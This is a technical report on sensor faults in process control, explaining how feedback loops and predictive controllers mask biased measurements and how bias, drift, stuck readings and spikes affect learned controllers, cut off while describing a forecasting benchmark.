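# Sensor Faults and Recalibration in Learned Process Controllers

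## How a measurement reaches a controller and how it can be wrong

Process control is the automatic regulation of plants in which material flows, reacts or separates, such as refineries, chemical plants and waterworks. A controller compares measurements of the process with the values the operators want and adjusts valves, pumps or heaters accordingly. Most controllers do this with fixed formulas that engineers tune by hand. Some plants now also use learned controllers, which make decisions using a model fitted to plant records or simulation output.

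Both kinds of controller act on readings that can be wrong. In *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, Balaban, Saxena and colleagues define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the signal while the system itself is behaving normally. Unless the deviation is detected, the controller responds to it as it would to a real change in the process.

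A large plant has many measurements that can be wrong. According to McMillan's *Essentials of Modern Measurements and Final Elements in the Process Industry*, a continuous plant with 1,000 online measurements would typically have 600 of flow, 200 of temperature, 100 of pressure, 80 of level and only 20 of composition or physical properties. Composition and physical properties are the quantities closest to product quality, so those quantities have the fewest instruments.

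### The path of one reading

In this example, the true temperature in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points, is 150 °C. The sensor is a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces a few thousandths of a volt depending on how much hotter it is than a reference point. It usually sits inside a thermowell, a closed metal tube that protects it from the fluid. Heat takes time to cross the tube, usually a few seconds according to McMillan, but minutes if the tube is heavy or an air gap separates it from the sensor. Even a perfect thermocouple's reading therefore lags behind the fluid's temperature.

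A transmitter converts the tiny voltage into a standard signal, usually a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA), where 4 mA represents the bottom of the chosen range and 20 mA the top. The textbook page *4 to 20 mA Analog Current Signals* uses a range of 50 to 250 °C, in which our 150 °C becomes 12 mA. The transmitter also smooths the signal to suppress noise. Some manufacturers ship it with smoothing switched on, which can make its response too slow for a fast process. Newer devices add digital messages to the same wires, or replace the current with a digital or wireless signal. To save battery, a wireless transmitter may send a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, so smaller changes never reach the control system.

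In some instruments, the transmitter's calculation magnifies errors. One common flowmeter uses a plate with a hole in it. The transmitter measures the pressure drop across the plate and calculates the flow, which is proportional to the square root of that drop. At one-fifth of full flow, the pressure drop is only one twenty-fifth of its full value, so the same small pressure error causes a percentage error in the flow 25 times as large as it would at full flow.

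The current then goes to the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers. An input card converts it to a number with limited resolution. By McMillan's figures, the 12-bit cards of the 1980s could distinguish temperatures only in steps of about 0.25 °C over a 500 °C span. Software then scales the number into degrees, filters it again, checks it against alarm limits and stores it under a named data point, or tag, usually with a quality flag that marks it good, uncertain or bad. The scaling has to match the transmitter's range, which depends on the technician setting both correctly. If someone configures the DCS for 0 to 250 °C while the transmitter still runs from 50 to 250 °C, the transmitter sends 12 mA, half of full scale, at 150 °C, but the operator's screen shows 125 °C.

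Conventional control loops take the value at this point. A learned controller often runs on a separate computer and receives the value through a data server, a program that passes tag values between systems. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arrangement for a controller made by Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company that employs most of the paper's authors. A dedicated station exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a widely used communication standard. Each extra link can add delay, attach the wrong tag to an input, or drop the quality flag.

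The DCS also sends its values to a historian, a database that archives them, usually in compressed form, and supplies training data. Donepudi and colleagues list two years of process history as the raw material for Yokogawa's controllers. But an archived signal can differ from the live one, so a model can learn from one version of a signal and run on another. McMillan notes that trend charts may show a slope where the instrument produced steps, because the historian has smoothed them.

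The measurement changes one last time inside the learned controller, which commonly rescales each input by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical size of its fluctuations. Suppose our thermocouple reads 3 °C too high. That error is a tenth of a standard deviation if the temperature typically varied by 30 °C during training, but three standard deviations if the plant held the temperature to within about 1 °C, which puts the input at the edge of the training data.

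### Conventional and learned controllers

The standard feedback controller is the PI controller, for "proportional-integral". It works on the error *e*, the setpoint (the target value) minus the measured value:

output = *K* × (*e* + (1/*T*) × ∫ *e* d*t*)

The constants *K* and *T* are tuning settings. If the setpoint is 152 °C and the reading is 150 °C, the first term opens the steam valve in proportion to the 2-degree error. The second term adds up the error over time and keeps opening the valve until the reading reaches 152 °C. The temperature is the controlled variable, and the valve position is the manipulated variable. Many controllers offer a third term that depends on how fast the error is changing, hence the name PID, but McMillan says most loops run without it. The formula uses one reading and one setpoint, with no description of the plant.

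Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to choose its moves. At each step, perhaps once a minute, the controller starts from the current readings and predicts the controlled variables over the next minutes or hours. It searches for the sequence of moves that keeps the predictions closest to their targets without breaking any limits, makes only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh readings. MPC often adjusts the setpoints of PI-type loops below it. In McMillan's example of a bioreactor, a vessel for growing cells, MPC adjusts the setpoints for acidity, dissolved oxygen and glucose, and the loops change the reagent and air flows to reach them.

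Learning can enter this structure in several places. A neural network can replace the plant model inside MPC while the search for the best moves stays the same. The attraction is speed and convenience. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that MPC for strongly nonlinear processes needs a detailed model, and that computing the best solution in real time is typically impossible. A learned layer can also choose setpoints and leave the valves to ordinary PI loops, in which case one bad reading may cause errors in the upper layer, the lower loop or both.

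The most direct design is a policy, a function that goes straight from readings to valve positions. Engineers usually obtain one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, normally in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. The best-documented plant example controls a butadiene column at the Yokkaichi works of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because, according to plant staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, neither the DCS nor advanced control had managed to automate them. The policy ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, and ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa announced its formal adoption in a joint release the following year (Yokogawa, 2023). An ENEOS Materials manager says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*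 (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, that it has now been in routine use for more than four years. It works within rule-based limits, the DCS alarms and interlocks (automatic protective shutdowns) stay active, and operators can switch it off. The manager says it has handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C, daily changes in feed and regular shutdowns, among other conditions, but he gives no result for a faulty instrument.

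A larger installation runs at the Kawasaki refinery of ENEOS Corporation, part of the same group. ENEOS (2024) says that an AI system has operated a crude oil distillation unit there continuously since January 2024, monitoring 24 key quantities and adjusting 13 valves at once. The company does not say what type of model the system uses. The unit has as many as 930 sensors. If one in a hundred were off, about nine readings would be wrong.

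Other learned models only advise. At Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, Evonik uses models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios to recommend energy-saving settings on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use them. The operator can stop a bad reading from affecting the valve, but has to judge a recommendation based on that same reading. Advisory use is closer to the usual practice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level of a plant. The examples for the DCS and the historian are spotting equipment problems, predicting maintenance and supporting operators' decisions.

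### The forms a fault can take

One equation covers most gradual and constant errors:

measured value = (1 + *g*) × true value + *b* + *d* × *t* + noise

Here *g* is the gain error, which is proportional to the true value; *b* is the bias, a constant offset that is positive when the sensor reads high; and *d* is the drift rate, which multiplies the time *t* since the last good calibration. If *g* is 0.02, *b* is 1 °C and *d* is 0.1 °C per month, then after ten months a true 150 °C reads 150 + 3 + 1 + 1, or 155 °C, before noise. The mis-scaled DCS described earlier fits the same equation, with a gain error of 0.25 and a bias of −62.5 °C.

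The 155 °C reading alone is not enough to determine how much of the 5-degree error comes from gain and how much from bias. Checking the sensor against one known temperature gives the total error at that temperature, and separating the two requires a second known temperature.

Stuck, spiking and missing readings need separate treatment because the measurement stops tracking the true value or jumps away from it. The causes below are typical, and those for gain error, bias and drift come from Balaban and colleagues' catalogue of thermocouple faults.

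| Fault | What the reading does | A typical physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gain error | Is wrong by a fixed proportion | The sensor's leads change thickness, and so resistance |
| Bias | Is wrong by a fixed amount | The thermocouple's reference point warms or cools |
| Drift | Moves away slowly | Long exposure to heat changes the metal's composition |
| Noise | Fluctuates at random | Nearby electrical equipment interferes with the cable |
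| Stuck | Stays constant | A plugged pressure line traps the old pressure |
| Spike | Jumps briefly | A loose connection makes and breaks contact |
| Missing | Disappears | Someone cuts the cable, or a battery dies |

Real drift need not follow the straight line *d* × *t*, and the gain can drift as well as the bias. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites an electrochemical sensor whose data sheet allows its gain to move by up to 5% a year. Drift rates also vary widely between instruments. Manufacturers quote the drift of acidity (pH) probes in percent per month, and Balaban and colleagues report that heat can shift a resistance thermometer, the main alternative to a thermocouple, by several degrees a year. McMillan says that a modern pressure transmitter takes ten years to drift as far as its analog predecessor did in one. However, most American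 refineries and chemical plants date from the 1960s and 1970s, and he notes that some still have their original instruments.

Researchers do not agree on the names of these faults, which makes results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), a test suite for prediction models, simulates "drift" by adding the same offset to every reading in the model's input window, which this report calls a bias. This makes some sense, since a model that takes in only the last hour of data cannot distinguish a drift that began months ago from a constant offset. But a good score on that test is weak evidence that a model can handle an error that is still growing.

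### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault is one that the control system can detect from the signal itself. A 4–20 mA signal makes this possible because a valid measurement never produces zero current, while a cut wire does. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, based its NE 43 convention on this. According to Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, currents between 3.8 and 20.5 mA carry a measurement, and a current of 3.6 mA or less, or of 21 mA or more, signals a failure. The control system can then mark the value as bad and raise an alarm.

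A silent fault produces a wrong measurement that still looks valid. NE 43 does not protect against such faults. In *No standard adequately addresses instrument failure modes for security and safety*, the control-security specialist Weiss (2017) objects that a dead sensor does not count as failed under NE 43 if its current stays between 4 and 20 mA. Weiss says this has happened several times but does not describe the cases. The same type of fault can be loud or silent. A signal stuck at 0 mA is loud, while one stuck at 12 mA gives a plausible reading of 150 °C. Similarly, a bias of 100 °C will probably trip an alarm limit, but a bias of 3 °C will not.

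A missing value is easier to handle than one that is only a few degrees out, because the gap is easy to detect and engineers can decide in advance whether to hold the valve where it is, switch to another sensor, or hand the loop to an operator. A plausible wrong value triggers none of these responses. The controller gives it the same weight as a correct value and adjusts the process accordingly. The wrong value is also stored in the historian, where a future learned controller may train on it. Catching the error requires a second source of information, such as another sensor, a laboratory sample or a model's estimate, and a disagreement between the two does not alone show which is wrong.

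Balaban and colleagues mention the term "tame" for faults whose signal stays close to the normal range and moves with the real quantity, and they suggest that bias and drift may belong in this group. Drift is harder to spot than bias. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) shows why, using simulated faults in a meter that measures oil, gas and water flowing together. A model forecast the meter's readings, and an alarm was based on the average and spread of the difference between forecast and reading. Complete failure pushed both past their thresholds, a loss of precision widened the spread, and a sudden bias shifted the average. A slow linear drift left the spread unchanged and moved the average so gradually that it could be mistaken for a natural change in working conditions.

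## How feedback control hides a biased measurement

Wastewater plants blow air into tanks so that bacteria can break down the pollution. A controller adjusts the air flow to hold the dissolved oxygen at a setpoint, such as 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Suppose the oxygen probe suddenly starts to read 1.0 mg/L too high. The operator's screen briefly shows 3.0 mg/L. The controller cuts the air flow, the oxygen in the water falls, and the reading returns to 2.0 mg/L. The trend on the screen then looks normal, but the water contains only 1.0 mg/L of oxygen.

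### Why the reading returns to the setpoint

Let *x* be the true value, *b* the bias and *r* the setpoint. The controller receives the reading *y* = *x* + *b* and works on the error *r* − *y*. The integral term of a PI controller keeps changing the air flow for as long as that error is not zero, so the loop can settle only when

*y* = *r*, and therefore *x* = *r* − *b*

Åström (2020) states in the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* that if a loop with integral action is stable, its error at equilibrium must be zero, whether or not the plant is linear. The controller computes that error from the sensor reading, so the result also holds when the sensor is wrong.

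A bias of +1.0 mg/L therefore leaves the water at 1.0 mg/L. A bias of −1.0 mg/L leaves it at 3.0 mg/L, and the blowers use more electricity than the bacteria need. The same thing happens in an electrolyzer, which uses an electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. According to *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), if the control design ignores a sensor fault, the measured current converges to the setpoint but the true current does not.

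Feedback control can mask only a limited bias. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that integral action removes a lasting deviation only if the loop is stable and has enough control authority. Here, enough authority means that the blowers can deliver the air flow the controller commands. With a bias of +2.5 mg/L, the water would have to contain −0.5 mg/L of oxygen for the reading to match the setpoint of 2 mg/L, which is impossible. The air flow falls to its minimum, the oxygen drops towards zero, and the reading stays near 2.5 mg/L. The operator can now see that something is wrong, but the bacteria are already short of oxygen.

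A slow drift does not even produce the initial bump. If the bias grows at a rate *d*, the controller lowers the true value at the same rate, and a very small steady error is enough to make the integral term do this. This error equals *d* × *T* / (*K* × *P*), where *K* and *T* are the PI settings and *P* is the change in oxygen per unit of air flow. For a drift of 0.1 mg/L per day, with *T* at 10 minutes and *K* × *P* equal to 2, the reading sits about 0.0003 mg/L above the setpoint, which is too small to notice on a trend chart.

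### How much of the error reaches the plant

Without integral action, a loop passes on only part of the bias. The part depends on the loop gain *L*, the factor by which the controller and the plant together multiply a change in the reading. With *L* = 4, a rise of 0.1 mg/L in the reading makes the controller cut the air by enough to lower the true oxygen by 0.4. Writing Δ for the change from the state before the fault, Δ*x* = −*L* × Δ*y* and Δ*y* = Δ*x* + *b*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

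Δ*x* = −*L*/(1 + *L*) × *b*, and Δ*y* = 1/(1 + *L*) × *b*

For *L* = 4 and a bias of +1.0, the true value falls by 0.8 and the reading rises by 0.2. An operator who mistakes the 0.2 rise for the whole bias underestimates the bias by a factor of five.

| Loop gain *L* | Change in the true value | Change in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
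| 19 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| Integral action, after settling | −1.0 | 0 |

The textbook chapter *Controller Design* derives the same fractions for errors that vary with time, where the loop gain depends on how fast the error varies. With integral action, the gain grows without limit as the error varies more slowly, which is why the last row of the table shows complete transfer.

Tighter control therefore passes more of the sensor's error to the plant. Engineers accept this because the same high gain shrinks real disturbances to 1/(1 + *L*) of their original size. The two fractions, *L*/(1 + *L*) and 1/(1 + *L*), add up to one, so no tuning can reduce the effect of both a slow disturbance and an equally slow sensor error. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, measurement noise tends to occur at higher frequencies, so designers typically keep the loop gain low there and high for slow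 disturbances. This does not remove a constant bias, which has a frequency of zero. The PID loop described in Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) rejects fast sensor noise but lets a slow bias through into the system.

The harm this does depends on the process and the fault. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 building zones in which ventilation speeds up once measured carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. At the strongest drift, 7% of the controller's decisions differed from those of a controller with access to the true values, but the share of time above the limit changed by only about 0.2 percentage points. The simulated drift rose and fell around an average of zero, so too much ventilation at one time or place could offset too little at another. Saad Saoud says a persistent bias may do more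 damage but did not test one.

### The disturbance estimate in predictive control

MPC lacks the integral term of a PI controller, but it needs something with the same effect because no plant model is exact. At each step the controller subtracts the model's prediction from the reading, treats the difference as a disturbance, and adds it to its predictions of future outputs. In *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2026) write the measurement as the model's output plus a constant, *y* = *Cx* + *d*, which is exactly the form of a sensor bias.

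In the earlier oxygen tank example, the model predicts 2.0 mg/L at the present air flow and the probe reads 3.0, so the disturbance estimate becomes +1.0. The controller then cuts the air until the model predicts 1.0, because 1.0 plus the estimate equals the setpoint of 2.0. If the extra oxygen is real, perhaps because less pollution is arriving, the cut correctly brings the water from 3.0 back to 2.0. If the probe is biased, the same cut takes the water from 2.0 to 1.0. In both cases the reading ends at 2.0 and the estimate at +1.0.

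Replacing the plant model with a learned one does not remove the problem. Heinze Faro and colleagues' controller predicts from recorded sequences of inputs and outputs, without fitted equations, and subtracts its disturbance estimate from the measurements in the same way. They compare it with the velocity form, which works with changes in the inputs and corrects for a constant disturbance without estimating it separately. In their simulations, the two controllers reject disturbances similarly. But the explicit estimate is more useful for finding faults, because engineers can plot it and investigate why it changed.

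Commercial products have long used this kind of correction. In a 1999 vendor survey by Qin and Badgwell (2003), nine of the ten MPC products compared, including two with neural-network models, used a constant output disturbance for feedback. The tenth, from Shell, used a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state from a weighted combination of the model's predictions and the readings.

A biased measurement can also cause the controller to push a plant past its limits. MPC often holds a plant close to its limits, and the corrected predictions it checks against them contain the bias. If a column must not exceed 160 °C and its sensor reads 3 °C low, the controller can run it at 163 °C while the sensor shows 160 °C. *Integrating model based fault diagnosis with model predictive control* (2005) studied such faults in a simulated reactor and in an experiment with two connected heated tanks.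 Conventional MPC left the true values away from their setpoints and could let them break their limits. A version that diagnosed the fault and corrected the model in the right place removed the offset and kept the true values within their limits.

Adding more disturbance estimates to conventional MPC does not solve this, because their number cannot exceed the number of measurements. If a plant has ten measurements and ten estimates all represent changes in the process, none remains for sensor faults. The method in Deshpande, Patwardhan and Narasimhan's *Intelligent state estimation for fault tolerant nonlinear predictive control* chooses what to estimate after the readings depart from the model's predictions. It fits a separate model for each suspected cause, such as a biased sensor, a stuck sensor or a changed disturbance, to a recent window of data and picks the one that explains the data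 best. This can work when the causes affect the other measurements differently. For example, a real rise in a reactor's temperature also changes the reaction rate and so the concentrations, whereas a sensor bias affects them only through the controller's response. The method needs a good process model and an equation for each fault, and its tests were simulations.

### Where the evidence goes

The bias disappears from the controlled variable but shows up elsewhere, first of all in the manipulated variable. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2020), in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, studied how sudden and steadily growing disturbances appear in a single PID-type loop. They suggest that charting the controlled and manipulated variables separately may make it easier to understand what happened.

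In the oxygen tank, the evidence of the bias is a lower air flow. In a simple model, oxygen enters the water in proportion to the air flow and to the gap between the oxygen level and saturation, which is about 9 mg/L. The gap is 7 mg/L when the true level is 2.0 mg/L and 8 mg/L when it is 1.0 mg/L, so supplying the same oxygen at the lower level takes 12.5% less air. An operator could easily attribute that drop to a lighter pollution load, which often varies by more than that within a day.

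Downstream measurements can help distinguish the two explanations. Bacteria that remove ammonia slow down when oxygen is short, so an ammonia analyzer at the outlet may show a rise that a weaker load would not produce. Mass balances provide another check. Suppose a flow loop holds the feed to a tank at a reading of 100 m³/h, the meter reads 5 m³/h too high, and the outflow is a true 100 m³/h. According to the readings, the level should stay constant, but the tank loses 5 m³ every hour.

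A balance reveals a bias only if the biased measurement appears in it, as a study of heating and ventilation shows. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) uses a public set of simulated data covering a full year at one-minute intervals. In an air handling unit, outdoor air mixes with air returning from the rooms, passes over a cooling coil and goes back to the rooms as supply air. The data include cases in which the supply-air sensor reads 2 or 4 °C too high or too low. The controller adjusts the cooling to compensate, so the supply-air readings stay in their usual range.

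The correlation between the supply-air and mixed-air temperature readings changed much more. It was −0.33 in the fault-free data, −0.74 when the supply sensor read 2 °C high, and +0.96 when it read 4 °C low. In July and August, however, the correlation was weak with or without most of the faults, so those two sensors alone would have been little help in detecting them.

Chahine and Noura therefore built a virtual sensor for each temperature, a regression model that predicts it from the other measurements, including valve and damper positions. If the supply sensor reads 4 °C low, the controller reduces the cooling until the air is 4 °C warmer than the setpoint. The sensor then reads the setpoint, but the valve position and the other temperatures are consistent with warmer air, so the model predicts a higher temperature than the sensor reads, and this difference reveals the fault.

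Each method's score is the probability that a faulty day looks more abnormal than a healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An energy balance on the mixing box, which lies upstream of the faulty sensor, never scored above 0.53 for these biases. The virtual sensors scored 0.9992 for the +2 °C bias and 1.0 for the other three. At a fixed alarm threshold, they caught 83% of the days with the +2 °C bias and raised no false alarms. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical check of whether all the readings vary together as usual, also scored 1.0 here, but only 0.63 to 0.90 for biased room sensors in a second type of unit.

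Finding the faulty instrument was harder than detecting the fault. With biases of 4 °C, the biased supply-air sensor had the highest anomaly score. With biases of 2 °C, the healthy mixed-air sensor ranked first and the biased sensor second, so a technician who followed the ranking would have started with the wrong instrument. Comparing commanded and actual valve positions gave a clearer result, since they agreed when a sensor was biased and disagreed when a valve was stuck. These results come from simulations with constant biases, without the sensor noise, missing data and gradual drift of a real building.

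The relationships can also come from physics. *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units* (Mattera, Quevedo and colleagues, 2018) derives virtual sensors from the physical relations inside the unit, to avoid the cost and space of duplicate instruments. *A Distributed Architecture for HVAC Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation* (Reppa, Papadopoulos and colleagues) addresses buildings where several sensors may fail at once. It gives each part of the system its own diagnostic program and lets the programs exchange information.

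### Masked faults in training data

The data historian stores the sensor reading, so the archive shows a steady 2.0 mg/L throughout the fault. Engineers preparing training data usually remove gaps, impossible values and values with a bad quality flag. These steps don't remove a masked bias, because the recorded controlled variable looks normal.

The error enters the learned model through the other columns, such as air flow. Suppose the probe was correct for half of the training period and read 1.0 mg/L high for the other half. Under the simple air-flow model above, a load that needed 100 units of air in the first half needed 87.5 in the second, but the archive records oxygen as 2.0 mg/L in both. A learned model that weights the two halves equally will predict about 94 units. After someone cleans the probe, that prediction will be too low to hold the setpoint.

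Experiments on the plant do not necessarily correct for a biased sensor. Process Perfecter, one of the neural-network products in Qin and Badgwell's survey, took its dynamics from plant tests and its steady-state relationships from historical data. A constant bias cancels out in the tests because they measure changes in a reading, but it remains in the historical data. Reinforcement learning on such records can also miss the fault if the score depends on how close the reading is to the setpoint, because months with a faulty sensor then score as well as months with a working one.

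Fault detectors trained on the archive have the same problem. Chahine and Noura warn that their virtual sensors would learn an undetected fault as normal behaviour and become less sensitive to it. They suggest training on data from commissioning, or from a period that inspection or maintenance has confirmed as fault-free, but they did not measure how much an undetected fault in the training data would reduce sensitivity.

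## How a sensor fault changes what a learned controller does

A PI controller uses one measurement, and its formula determines how it responds to a bias. A learned controller may have dozens of inputs, and training sets how strongly each one affects the valves. The damage a faulty sensor can do therefore depends on how strongly the model's output responds to its reading.

### Why a model can depend on one sensor

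Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature. Their random errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 °C and 0.3 °C, and a model has to estimate the true temperature from both readings. Training looks for the weights with the smallest average squared error on past data. These are proportional to one divided by the square of each standard deviation, which gives 100 for the first sensor and about 11 for the second. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1:

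estimate = 0.9 × reading 1 + 0.1 × reading 2

If the better sensor develops a bias of +1.0 °C, the estimate rises by 0.9 °C. The same bias in the worse sensor would raise it by only 0.1 °C. Equal weights would limit the error to 0.5 °C in either case, but would raise the everyday noise in the estimate from 0.095 °C to 0.16 °C. If neither sensor failed during training, nothing in the training data rewards the safer equal weights.

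In a loop with integral action, these weights can also mislead the operator. The controller holds the estimate at the setpoint, say 150 °C, so the true temperature settles at 149.1 °C. The healthy sensor reads 149.1 °C and the faulty one 150.1 °C, so an operator who compares them with the setpoint will probably suspect the healthy one.

Training can also favour one sensor without fitting clean data any better. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analyse a model with two sources that each carry some unique information and some shared information. If the shared information should have a total weight of 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit clean data perfectly, so 0.05 and 0.95 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5. But if the second source's copy of the shared information is wrong by 1.0, the output moves by 0.95 with the uneven weights and by 0.5 with the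 even ones.

In this linear example, standard least squares gives the even split. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps from random starting values. Both weights multiply the same number, so each step changes them equally, and any difference between their starting values remains. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce models that are equally accurate but differ in their vulnerability to a sensor fault. Kim and Ghosh had the cameras and laser scanners of self-driving cars in mind, but the algebra applies to any two instruments with overlapping information.

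Some training methods reduce the number of sensors a controller uses. Turan and Jäschke (2024), in *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems*, trained a neural network to control a simulated distillation column with 25 stages. Their method multiplies each measurement by an adjustable factor and penalizes large factors, so the factors for less useful measurements shrink towards zero and engineers can drop those measurements. This can avoid the need for expensive instruments and exclude unreliable ones, but it leaves fewer accurate readings to offset a faulty one. The method also does not guarantee that it keeps the best set of measurements.

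### Sensitivity of the action to each input

For a complete policy, the equivalent of these weights is the sensitivity, the derivative of the action *u* with respect to a reading *y*:

*S* = ∂*u*/∂*y*

If a controller's action changes by *S* for each unit change in a sensor reading, a small bias *b* in that reading changes the action by about *S* × *b* before the plant responds. For example, if a policy opens a cooling valve by 10 percentage points for each extra degree Celsius, a bias of 0.3 °C opens it 3 percentage points further.

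In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for industrial air compressors in simulation and calculated its sensitivity to each input by averaging the size of the derivative over many operating states. They also fed the controller hand-made inputs and used SHAP, a method that divides each decision into contributions from the inputs. The system pressure and the forecast of air demand dominated the decisions, while readings from the individual compressors mattered less. A maintenance team could use such a ranking to decide which instruments to check first.

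The ranking depends on the units, because learned controllers usually rescale their inputs. In the thermocouple example from the first section, a bias of 3 °C was between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations, depending on how much the temperature varied during training. If a network moves a valve by 5 points per standard deviation, the resulting error is between 0.5 and 15 points, assuming the network responds in the same way that far from its usual data. The sensor that needs the most attention can therefore be one that measures a quantity the plant has always controlled tightly.

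An average also hides differences between operating points. Many neural networks use the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. A very simple policy for a cooling valve might be

valve opening (%) = 50 + 20 × tanh((*T* − 150)/2)

where *T* is the temperature reading. At 150 °C, a bias of +1 °C opens the valve by a further 9.2 points. At 154 °C, where the curve is almost flat, it adds less than half a point. Policies that choose between fixed actions, such as switching a compressor on or off, are more extreme. Most small errors change nothing, but near a switching point a tiny error changes the whole action. A fault test at one operating point is therefore poor evidence about another.

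The sensitivity describes how the action changes, but the effect on the plant also depends on feedback. If the faulty sensor measures the controlled variable, the loop-gain formula from the previous section gives the final error, with *S* as the controller's part of the gain. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues note in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently hold a variable exactly at its setpoint. A learned policy may therefore pass on only part of a constant bias. Engineers can remove the offset from the setpoint by giving the policy the accumulated error as an extra input, but if the policy then holds the faulty reading at its setpoint, the whole bias reaches the plant.

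The controller uses some inputs, such as the feed flow to a column, the outdoor temperature and the demand forecast for the compressors, only to anticipate disturbances. Its actions do not change these readings, so feedback cannot correct an error in them, and the error reaches the valve in full for as long as it lasts.

Suppose a feed meter reads 5 m³/h too high and the policy adds 2 kg/h of steam for each extra m³/h of feed. The column then receives 10 kg/h too much steam. If each extra kg/h raises the temperature by 0.1 °C, the column runs 1 °C too hot. A feedback loop with a healthy temperature sensor can reduce this error to 0.2 °C with a loop gain of 4, or to zero with integral action.

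In a conventional design, an engineer chooses which inputs the controller uses to anticipate disturbances and can limit their influence, whereas in a learned policy both depend on training. If the policy learns from the records of a well-run plant, the controlled variable has barely moved, so inputs such as feed flow may explain most of the valve movements. The resulting policy can rely heavily on anticipation and have only weak feedback to correct the errors caused by a faulty feed meter.

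### Bias, drift, stuck readings and spikes

The effect of each fault also depends on whether the policy uses only the latest readings or a history of them. A policy can use history through a fixed window of past values or through a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Bezold and colleagues' compressor controller uses a recurrent network.

**Bias.** A policy that uses only the latest readings responds to a bias as if the plant had moved to a different operating point. Turan and Jäschke prepared their column controller for such errors by training it on simulated runs, each with a random measurement error that stayed constant throughout the run. They point out that a controller without memory cannot learn to recognize the bias, since any error can accompany any state of the column. Training can only find a policy that performs acceptably on average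 over all the biases.

A history of readings helps for a limited time. Suppose a policy uses the latest temperature and the change over the past ten minutes. If a bias of +1.0 °C appears, the policy responds to both a higher level and an apparent rise for the next ten minutes. Once every reading in the window contains the bias, the apparent rise disappears and only the error in the level remains. Even a longer history does not distinguish a bias from a real disturbance unless other measurements respond differently to the two.

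**Drift.** A drift of 0.1 °C per day changes the reading by about 0.004 °C over a one-hour window, far less than the noise of most sensors. The history therefore always looks normal, while the action moves away from the correct one by *S* times the accumulated error. With a curved or switching policy, the action can move unevenly. Weeks of drift may have almost no effect until the reading crosses a switching point, when the action changes abruptly. An engineer investigating the change that day will find nothing unusual in the sensor's recent trend.

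When a sensor sticks, the policy stops responding to real changes through that input. For example, if a temperature estimate gives the better of two sensors a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the better one sticks, a real rise of 2 °C increases the estimate by only 0.2 °C.

Integral action can make the result much worse. Suppose the better sensor sticks at 149.5 °C, half a degree below the setpoint. The controller keeps heating until the weighted estimate reaches 150 °C, which happens only when the healthy sensor reads 154.5 °C and the process is 4.5 °C too hot. If the policy uses a history of readings, the stuck sensor also fills the window with identical values. Real signals contain noise, so training may have included few such windows, and the network's response to them is hard to predict.

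A one-reading **spike** causes a policy without memory to make one wrong move, and the policy recovers at the next reading. Slow processes absorb much of the effect, because a valve in the wrong position for a minute has little effect on a large tank. A policy that averages its last ten readings turns a spike of 10 °C into an error of 1 °C that lasts for ten steps. In a recurrent network, the effect can last longer.

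Filtering out spikes can also worsen a controller's decisions. In the smart-building simulation described in the previous section, Saad Saoud tested a controller that used the median of the last three readings, which removes any single spike. It disagreed with an ideal controller in 6.31% of decisions, compared with 2.59% for the controller that used raw readings, because the median responds late to real changes.

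### What forecasting tests measure

Some learned controllers contain a forecasting model, such as the neural network inside a predictive controller, so forecasting tests can show part of how a sensor fault affects them. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* presents the most systematic of these tests, SensorFault-Bench, which corrupts the readings a model receives and compares its forecast with what really happened. The four datasets cover air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic around San Francisco. Each model receives 96 hours of readings and forecasts the next 6 or 96 hours.

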